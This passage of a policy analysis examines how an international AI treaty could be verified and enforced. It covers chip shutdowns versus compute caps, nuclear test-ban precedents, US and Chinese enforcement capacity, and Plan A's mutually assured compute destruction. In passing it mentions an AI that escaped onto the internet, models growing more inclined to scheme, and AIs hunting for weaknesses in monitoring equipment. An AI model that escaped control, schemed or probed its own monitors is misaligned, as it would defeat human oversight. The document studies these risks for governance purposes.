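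Kokotajlo also points out that if a hidden project could produce superintelligence in two years with 100,000 chips, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months with their much larger stocks. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want the big data centers switched off, even though a shutdown would leave a hidden project without competition.

The commenter who proposed dismantling argues that a covert project would also find it harder to use its AI in a world without much computing power. A secretly built system might design robots and drones, but somebody would have to build the factories, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, the cheaters could try to take control of some of the enormous data centers and robot industries that already existed. The commenter guesses that spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The argument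 about factories is good unless the AI could do serious damage with software alone.

### Who would want to cheat

A cap lets AI companies keep their customers and stay in business, so they have less reason to fight the agreement. A chip shutdown would end all their AI income. It would also deprive hospitals, businesses and armed forces of systems they might depend on, and many of them would look for exceptions. A training halt is less disruptive because people can keep using the models they already have.

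Governments would also be tempted to cheat, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a generous one. Supporters of dismantling chip factories reply that countries frightened enough to destroy their own wouldn't want a secret AI project. Another commenter in the thread counters that governments that fear AI would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it.

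The AI Futures Project has some evidence from about 100 role-playing exercises, most of them set initially a few months before AI could automate AI research. In three or four, countries agreed to shut AI down and restart it slowly and openly, but the United States, China or both ran a covert project on smuggled chips. The players had agreed to the shutdown because they feared an AI that had escaped and was moving between computers on the internet, but that fear did not prevent the cheating. These were players' guesses about how governments would behave, and the exercises ended before it was clear whether the covert projects would succeed.

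Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders who suspected a covert project might have to choose between the risk that it would succeed and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

### The lesson of nuclear test bans

Governments have tried both a complete ban and a size limit on nuclear tests, and had different problems verifying each.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley says neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

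The numbers were hard to defend on technical grounds. Suppose, for example, that there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If better instruments cut the number of unexplained tremors to 20, three inspections would give them a 15% chance.

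The same arithmetic applies to AI. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If there were 200 suspicious buildings and one contained a banned cluster, 20 random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. If the cluster could be so small that 20,000 buildings seemed suspicious, the chance would be 0.1%.

In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty their countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from abroad, but it did not cover underground tests. The two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only large data centers could similarly push development into smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that cheaters would respond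 to a ban by spreading their training across many sites.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions near that size were easy to detect but hard to measure. The American government estimated that the seismic methods of the time were uncertain by about a factor of two, so a test at exactly the limit might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

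Geology made this worse because seismic waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than from the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same yield. As a rough illustration, suppose the difference was 0.35 on the magnitude scale, and that magnitude rises by 0.8 when the yield grows tenfold. Analysts who used the Nevada formula would then overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 270-kiloton one.

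In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. They then agreed on rules for measuring large tests on site, and the treaty came into force in December 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for numerical limits, which they think prevent arguments over vague wording. But the American and Soviet governments spent years arguing about measurements instead. A cap on FLOP could cause the same kind of dispute. If inspectors knew how long a cluster had run but not whether it averaged 25% or 50% of its peak speed, their estimate of the total FLOP would be uncertain by a factor of two. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by measuring known training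 runs together beforehand, as the Americans and Soviets did with explosions.

A complete ban on nuclear tests removes the need to measure yields, but it requires detecting much smaller explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network works well and detected a North Korean test of less than a kiloton in 2006. A country could still try to muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Even a limit of zero has caused disputes, since the United States has accused Russia of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which Russia denies.

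Nuclear testing differs from AI training in several ways. A nuclear explosion sends out waves that the tester can't switch off and that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. A training run has no equivalent signal, although it lasts for weeks or months, which gives inspectors more time. A kiloton is also a fixed amount of explosive energy, whereas a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model as algorithms improve.

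Missing a violation could also have very different consequences for AI than for nuclear weapons. One secret nuclear test would have done little for a country that already had thousands of warheads. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly has no such balance.

### Which policy is easier to verify

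At known data centers, a chip shutdown is much easier to verify than any policy that leaves the chips running. A training halt is only slightly easier to verify than a cap on FLOP, and each exception to the halt shrinks that advantage. A cap on capability is the hardest to verify, because inspectors and governments can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a system is too capable. For new chips, dismantling is the easiest to verify, while a training halt and a cap require the same tracking unless governments also stop production.

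No version of a halt or a cap makes hidden chips much easier to find. A cap can still work if a project goes undetected, as long as the legal projects are safe and ahead of it, whereas a halt relies on research restrictions to keep the undetected project slow.

A shutdown is easiest to verify on the day it begins, when inspectors need little more than meters and seals, but a covert project becomes more worrying each year that nobody else makes progress. A cap is hardest to verify at the start and should become easier as monitoring equipment improves. This favours starting with a shutdown even if governments eventually want a cap, provided they can bear the cost of leaving the chips off until the equipment works.

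## Whether governments can enforce the rules at home

Under most of the plans, foreign inspectors would do only a small part of the policing. MIRI's draft leaves each government to police its own chip owners, companies and researchers. Plan A likewise relies on American and Chinese regulators to supervise their own countries' companies, while each side checks the other's results. A treaty could therefore fail even if no government decided to cheat, because a company might break rules that its government couldn't or didn't bother to enforce.

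### Inability, neglect and connivance

Suppose inspectors find 2,000 unregistered H100s in a private company's warehouse. The government may have lacked the means to find the chips (inability), had the means but not used them (neglect), or known about the chips and let the company keep them (connivance).

| Cause | What happened | What inspectors might find if they looked further |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | the regulator had too few people to check the company's purchases | backlogs and missing records for every kind of company |
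| Neglect | an official received a tip and nobody followed it up | old files with no action, then quick action once foreigners complain |
| Connivance | somebody senior told the regulator to leave the company alone | gaps concentrated among companies with military or political connections, and delays in granting access |

The warehouse looks the same in all three cases, so one violation is weak evidence of the government's intentions, but a pattern of violations is stronger. If a national register misses 3% of chips regardless of who owns them, the regulator is probably weak. If it misses almost none at ordinary companies but 20% at military suppliers, someone probably arranged the omissions.

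A government could also hide a covert project by keeping its regulator too understaffed to discover it. The regulator's officials could then truthfully tell inspectors that they knew nothing about the project.

### The legal powers a treaty would need

The United States already has some of the powers that a treaty like MIRI's would require, but mostly for exports.

| Power | What American law offered in December 2026 | What a treaty would add |
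|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | records of exports | a list of who holds AI chips inside the country |
| Licensing | licences for exports | licences for data centers and training runs |
| Entry and inspection | checks on foreign buyers, and search warrants at home | routine entry to data centers |
| Technical staff | a small enforcement unit for all controlled exports | people who can check AI workloads |
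| Penalties | fines and prison for illegal exports | penalties for banned training, and power to switch chips off at once |
| Whistleblower protection | general laws, and a California law for some AI workers | protection for anyone who reports hidden chips |
| Authority over military sites | the president's command of the armed forces | a civilian regulator with a right to enter |

Inspectors face legal limits on entering private sites. The US Constitution generally requires a warrant to inspect a business without its consent, although courts make exceptions for closely regulated industries, and nuclear operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licenses. Congress could license data centers on the same terms, but that wouldn't help inspectors enter an office whose tenant never applied for a license.

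Rules are even harder to enforce at military sites. The US nuclear regulator supervises commercial reactors but not nuclear weapons plants, and a civilian AI regulator might well lack authority over military AI sites too.

Congress can also weaken a treaty when it writes the domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for challenge inspections, doesn't let countries refuse them. But the 1998 U.S. law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

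### How well the United States enforces its chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces American export controls, including those on AI chips. Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger" and asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas.

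The bureau may not get all of that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million for the whole agency. Congress enacted $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The agency also has trouble keeping staff, with turnover of nearly 20%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

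Enforcement of US export controls appears to have become tougher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts its civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In fiscal year 2025, its investigations led to 65 convictions, and officials made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that they had the goods and were using them as agreed. But these figures cover all export-controlled products, and some of those convicted had sent guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela.

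The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) shows how the checks can fail. It examined the bureau's efforts to keep goods from reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists chose shipments to check by searching through millions of records, largely by hand, which a senior official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist looked back 12 months and another five years, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the official guide to high-risk shipments.

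The bureau made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. In 94 of them, officials couldn't confirm what had happened to the goods or who the buyer was. The bureau's rules required it to put those buyers on a watch list, but it left 15 off and took nearly two years to add another. Officials blamed the workload, so the lapses were partly due to a lack of capacity. A 2020 audit had already found several of the same problems.

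The bureau also opened 290 cases over those two years and had closed only 7, because a case usually takes four or five years. That is far too slow for an AI treaty, since a cheater with 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in about three days. A regulator would need to be able to cut the power on suspicion, before guilt is settled.

The audit didn't cover AI chips, and the bureau has had more money since. But in December, CBS News reported more troubling allegations from insiders, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). They said that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips allegedly going to China had almost stopped in 2025, and that investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. The rise in penalties that year counts against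 these allegations. A foreign inspector who saw only stalled files couldn't tell whether interference or a shortage of investigators had caused the delay.

Policy has been inconsistent as well. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, while prosecutors were pursuing people for smuggling chips there. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that the government was sending "mixed messages" about how much the controls matter. Companies might also take a treaty limit less seriously if Washington kept granting exceptions to it.

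### Fines based on the price of a sale

The maximum administrative fine for an export violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, says this isn't enough to deter bad actors.

A broker who would make $3 million on a $10 million order could be fined at most $20 million, so the deal would be profitable on average unless the chance of being fined was above 15%. Prison is a further deterrent, and the people accused in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years if convicted. But proving a crime requires much stronger evidence and takes much longer than imposing a fine.

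This formula would work poorly for a treaty. A company that trained a banned model on chips it already owned would have made no sale, so there would be no transaction value to double. A treaty would need penalties that reflect the danger of the training run and apply to executives as well as companies.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The newest US AI commitments don't give the government these powers. Under the accord of September 2026, companies promised to maintain internal controls over their AI and to have outside auditors test them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Companies apparently choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the results.

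The White House has since set deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The six don't include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

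As of December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
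- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty needs because its evaluators could see unreleased work, including models that a rule about releases would not cover. But a treaty would also need powers over chip owners with no AI business, such as a broker with a warehouse. And if the allegations about stalled smuggling cases are even partly true, Congress might reconsider putting the new regulator in the same department.

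In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government makes good decisions for more than ten years. But the team says American domestic governance is one of the parts it is especially uncertain about, because that is a social and political question and further outside its expertise.

### China's control over its companies

China's government can direct individual companies much more easily than the US government can. After the United States opened the way for H200 chip sales to China, the Chinese government decided who could buy the chips and approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, also reviews many AI services before they launch. But its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop models without offering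 them to the public in China, and that exemption would cover a covert project.

In 2021 China banned one use of computing power, cryptocurrency mining. Data collected by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showed Chinese bitcoin mining falling to zero that July. By September the same data showed about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining in China, probably because miners had been hiding their locations. Local officials had sometimes helped them. A court later sentenced a former party chief of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a mining company and, according to Chinese accounts of the case, had told officials to falsify statistics and misclassify the company's electricity use.

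AI chips are more expensive and easier to trace than cryptocurrency mining machines, and Beijing would presumably care more about a treaty with Washington. Still, foreign inspectors shouldn't assume that every hidden cluster in China has the central government's approval. Electricity records can help inspectors find such clusters, but they are reliable only if the local officials who keep them are honest.

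State-run projects are a bigger worry. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so a civilian regulator would have little chance of inspecting the army's data centers. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. Beijing could use the same control over companies to shut down their training runs or to recruit them for secret ones.

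The regulators may have conflicts of interest too. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Four went to a state-owned institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry oversees the computing industry and would be an obvious candidate to enforce a treaty, so it could end up policing its own institute. Four chips are trivial, and the restrictions are American law, so the purchases are weak evidence about whether China would keep its own promises.

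Outsiders have trouble checking any of this today. According to a House letter quoted by the committee, American officials need advance permission to see where chip-making equipment went in China. That permission can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials. MIRI's draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours.

### Countries that host other people's chips

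Some large clusters are in countries with much smaller regulators. According to the House committee, ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, enough to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* in about a year. Before the deal, Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million. The new chips were part of a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion.

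In a case like this, the chips come from an American company, the building is in Malaysia and the user is Chinese. Each government could reasonably think another was responsible for checking the work. A treaty would have to assign that responsibility, probably by making the host country responsible for everything on its territory and the user's country responsible for its own companies.

Small countries can enforce rules when they try. In February 2025, police in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people in an investigation into Nvidia-powered servers diverted to China. But checking what computing is done inside a huge data center takes different skills from a raid, and the host country has a financial reason to avoid conflict with the biggest companies using its data centers.

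The United States polices some of these sites from abroad through export controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. Enforcement still requires site visits, and in 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted only six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

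### How many people a chip regime would need

An estimate can start from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It covers only the United States and rests on the following assumptions.

- **Large sites.** Assume that half of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide are American and that all of them contain AI chips.
- **Residents.** Each large site gets two, as at a nuclear plant. In the high case two inspectors are on duty day and night, which takes about ten people per site.
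- **Smaller registered sites.** Their number is a guess. Two inspectors spend a week on each visit, and each inspector has 40 weeks a year for visits. Sites get one visit a year in the low case and two in the others.
- **Support.** Each inspector needs one analyst, engineer or lawyer in the low case and two in the others.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 170 | 400 | 660 |
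| Resident inspectors | 340 | 800 | 6,600 |
| Smaller sites | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Visiting inspectors | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Support staff | 390 | 2,600 | 17,200 |
| Total | 780 | 3,900 | 25,800 |

The middle figure is 13 times the size of the BIS enforcement unit, and even the low one is larger than the unit Kessler asked for. None of the figures includes staff to search for hidden chips or supervise research. A chip shutdown would need fewer people, since sealed racks don't need resident inspectors.

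The estimate for support staff might be too low. In 2024 the nuclear regulator had about 2,800 employees and 54 plants to inspect, with roughly 25 other employees for each resident inspector. At that ratio, an agency with 800 resident inspectors would have about 21,000 employees. The comparison is rough because the nuclear regulator also licenses reactor designs and medical uses of radioactive material, but an AI regulator would have licensing work of its own.

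Hiring 3,900 people would be harder than paying for them. At BIS's current budget of about $400,000 per position, they would cost $1.6 billion a year, about as much as 50,000 H100s cost in 2025. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, or about 17 a year. Governments can hire much faster in an emergency. After September 11, 2001, the United States hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in about a year. But screeners needed only a few weeks' training, and AI companies would compete for anyone who could spot a disguised training run.

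### Whether chips are easier to police than other goods

The usual reply is that AI chips are easier to control than drugs, guns and most other things governments regulate, because a few large firms make and own most of them. A regulator could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with companies that have lawyers, accounts and a lot to lose. This argument holds up well for big data centers, and it's why the low estimate of 780 people isn't absurd.

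Enforcement works less well once chips have changed hands. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing chips that Nvidia had sold to computer makers. The chips' end users are often not Nvidia's customers, and Huang called knowing who they are "a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told the magazine that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. If that is right, even a company that follows the rules can lose track of its chips. Nvidia now has technology that helps verify where a chip is, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it.

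Monitoring one chip factory is much easier than monitoring a thousand, but someone still has to track where its products go, because the manufacturer can be deceived. TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that diverted them to Huawei, which American rules had barred from buying them.

A treaty would close some of these gaps. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a registered data center, brokers and front companies would have little to trade, so policing new chips would probably be easier than today's smuggling record suggests. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace, because investigators would have to reconstruct the same complicated sales that BIS struggles with now. They would also have to switch servers on, not just count them, to know that they were real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the defendants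 used dummy servers and false documents to deceive the people sent to check.

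## What happens after a violation is detected

After an inspector finds a server training a banned model, analysts have to decide what the discovery means, politicians have to believe them, and somebody has to act to stop the training. The project continues in the meantime. Even excellent verification won't deter a government that expects its rivals to notice its cheating and do nothing.

### From evidence to action

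Five things have to go right between a violation and an effective response:

1. A signal appears, such as an unexplained power load, a missing shipment or an informant's report.
2. Analysts correctly judge that it points to a violation.
3. Leaders believe the analysts.
4. The leaders, and any allies whose help they need, agree on a response.
5. The response stops the project before it gains a decisive lead.

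The table assumes, for illustration, that each step has the same chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows how much a cheater must stand to lose if the response works, relative to its gain if the project succeeds, for cheating to be a bad bet.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all five succeed | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the possible gain |
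|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 33% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 17% | 5 |

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of stopping a cheater's project is 33%. Perfect sensors would raise the first step to 100%, but the overall chance would rise only to 41%. In the earlier example of two countries bargaining over inspections, the host complied only if cheating had at least a 75% chance of failing. Better inspections alone could not reach that threshold if the four later steps stayed at 80%.

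In practice the steps depend on each other. A photograph of a bunker full of AI chips would persuade analysts, leaders and allies, while a faint anomaly might persuade none of them. How convincing the evidence is therefore matters, as well as how often verifiers find it. A government may also cheat because it thinks its rivals are indecisive, even if they would have acted.

### Evidence that leaders can explain away

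Nuclear deterrence benefits from an unusually clear signal, because radar stations can detect missiles in flight and each side knows that the other has them. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A asks how well deterrence would work if the only sign of a nuclear attack were a panel of experts, who often disagree, agreeing that someone had probably launched one. The critic thinks governments would have similarly uncertain evidence of a dangerous AI project.

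AI verification could easily produce only weak evidence of a violation. A re-run of a computation might not match its record, or a data center might use 4% more power than its declared jobs explain. The accused government will have an innocent explanation each time, and sometimes it will be true. Rejecting the explanation could wreck the treaty, while accepting it would do little immediate harm.

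In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, the commenter who imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper goes on to describe how the American regulator responds. It has 200 staff, some of whom joined because they were worried about an offshore data center harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, no catastrophe has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later, tests suggest that the new technique may be making models more inclined to scheme. The regulator takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East. The story is invented, but none of these delays requires anyone to be unusually foolish or dishonest.

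Plan A also raises this concern. In several of its hypothetical failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they supervise, or officials who want their own programme to succeed underestimate its risks.

Who makes an accusation affects how easily others can dismiss the evidence. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the two countries inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. The researchers think these inspectors' findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that auditors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland join the American and Chinese auditors at Plan A's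 research data centers.

### How long the INF Treaty took to fail

Governments can move slowly even when they are fairly sure of a breach, as they did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, whose inspections MIRI cites as a precedent. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. After its inspections ended in 2001, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

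| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the American account |
| 2013 | American officials raise their concerns with Russia |
| July 2014 | the United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| early 2017 | American officials say Russia has deployed the missile |
| October 2018 | President Trump says the United States will leave the treaty |
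| February 2019 | the United States gives the required six months' notice |
| August 2019 | the treaty ends |

Russia denied the violation and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it over longer distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty could allow, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Analysts had to combine the two sets of tests to conclude that the missile was banned. Washington kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources, and NATO as a whole didn't endorse the finding until December 2018. Russia also made accusations, including one about American missile-defence launchers in Romania.

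The treaty ended eleven years after the first tests and five years after the public accusation. The response also left Russia with the missiles and no treaty forbidding them.

By the simplified formula used earlier, a covert project with 500,000 H100s would also need roughly five years if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate. Leaders who feared extinction would presumably act faster than leaders did over a cruise missile that changed the military balance only slightly. But they would face the same obstacles: ambiguous tests, secret sources, hesitant allies and counter-accusations.

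### Inspections that nobody requests

A government can also avoid the problem by never asking for proof. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that countries have historically not used their right to a formal challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. Requesting one would offend that power and might achieve nothing.

This is a bad sign for enforcing AI agreements, because the most likely violators are great powers, which could also protect the countries that host their chips. A small coalition member that suspected a Chinese-run data center in Southeast Asia, or an American one in the Gulf, of a violation would have to decide whether to risk its trade and security over a suspicion that might be wrong.

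The team proposes that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would also get around the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft, if both countries accepted the rule beforehand. But automatic triggers need sensors, which would mostly be at declared sites, and every false alarm would lead to an intrusive inspection. Governments would also still have to agree on what to do about whatever the inspectors found.

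### Destroying the data centers

Plan A proposes settling the response in advance through mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The United States would build nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from the rival government. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it could withhold the messages and destroy the American data centers. The United States could do the same if it found that China had broken the deal.

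The plan has this fail-safe because it lets so many chips accumulate. In July 2026, Davidson argued in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this buildup could make a breakdown more dangerous than never having had a deal. He compared it to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The deal stops AI development just before an intelligence explosion, but total computing power then grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

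Davidson says the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On a Lawfare podcast in August, Kokotajlo guessed about three times. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 and extends Kokotajlo's guess to 2040.

| Year of breakdown | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up and duration, Davidson's figures | Speed-up and duration, Kokotajlo's guess |
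|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times, two weeks | 10 times, five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 600 times, 15 hours | 100 times, four days |

The shortest times are probably underestimates, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips don't remove the wait. But even if the true figure for 2040 were a month, the governments would have far less time to respond than they took with the INF Treaty.

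Knowledge accumulates along with chips. Because companies have to publish their research, a government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, so there would be more potential cheaters to watch. Each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an uncontrolled race was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A might create the danger it was meant to prevent.

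### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson doubts that verifiers could detect a violation fast enough. If they took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its best models and algorithms to a safe place. The cheater might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against looking for such weaknesses, though he admits that people trying to strengthen the equipment need to study them too.

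Destroying the data centers quickly could be just as hard. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson proposes keeping each country's military far from its own data centers. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, even though China and Europe might be cheating together.

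He is most worried that a government able to destroy its rival's data centers would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. Under MACD, the same fear would deter China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would respond by destroying China's data centers.

Carrying out the threat might not even help China win the race. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If only the stored chips survived, the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power and China 8%. China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth.

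A Chinese leader who mainly wanted to win would therefore have a reason to race instead, while one who mainly feared losing control of AI would have a good reason to destroy everything, since that would return the pace to roughly its 2030 level. The threat is credible only if leaders are still that frightened several years after signing, perhaps after several changes of president. Plan A gives the deal only about an even chance of lasting to 2040 in good shape.

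Acting on a violation also becomes harder and more destructive over time. Davidson points out that the cheater could rebuild quickly unless its rival also destroyed the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

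One fix he suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a mistake would be catastrophic. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 10% chance of wrecking the economy by accident within a decade.

A government could also use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines China deciding that it depends less on AI chips than the United States does, and starting the destruction to gain an advantage. China might worry about an unstable American president. Either government could refuse to sign because of such fears.

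### The reply from Plan A's authors

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments could carry out Plan A without MACD, though at greater risk. He thinks that if the deal broke down, for example in a crisis over Taiwan, frightened governments might fire missiles at data centers on each other's home soil, which could start a world war. MACD gives them a less violent way to disable those data centers, using kill switches that either government can operate.

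He calls the exchange of territory a "very dumb, non-technical mechanism" for anyone who thinks a rival could sabotage the switches. In a war, China would easily capture data centers in Mongolia, so their American owners would destroy them first. Only the data centers built since the deal would be lost.

This is a reasonable answer to the doubt about destroying the sites, though less so if the cheater has troops ready to defend them. It doesn't really answer the doubt about willingness, because Kokotajlo describes leaders who are already terrified that the other side will build superintelligence and attack, while Davidson worries about a leader with ambiguous evidence, a booming economy and perhaps two days to decide.

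Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers placed there because Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked.

### Holding back hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. A cheater would then have far fewer chips to use, so a breakdown would be less explosive and governments could pause more easily.

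He admits two large drawbacks. The first is that adding computing power is probably a safer way to improve AI than changing how it works. With enough chips, developers can use big models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient designs may reason in internal numbers that people can't follow. The second is that better software is likely to leak to covert projects.

Davidson thinks governments could reduce the leaks through better security and by favouring methods that only work with very many chips. Companies could also design their software and hardware together, so that stolen software ran badly on anyone else's machines. It is hard to say how well these measures would work, and the covert-project estimates discussed earlier depend heavily on this.

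He argues that starting with software keeps more options open. If software proved too dangerous, governments could build more data centers, though this would take a while. If they began with hardware and then found they couldn't detect violations quickly, they would have to destroy enormously valuable property in peacetime. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

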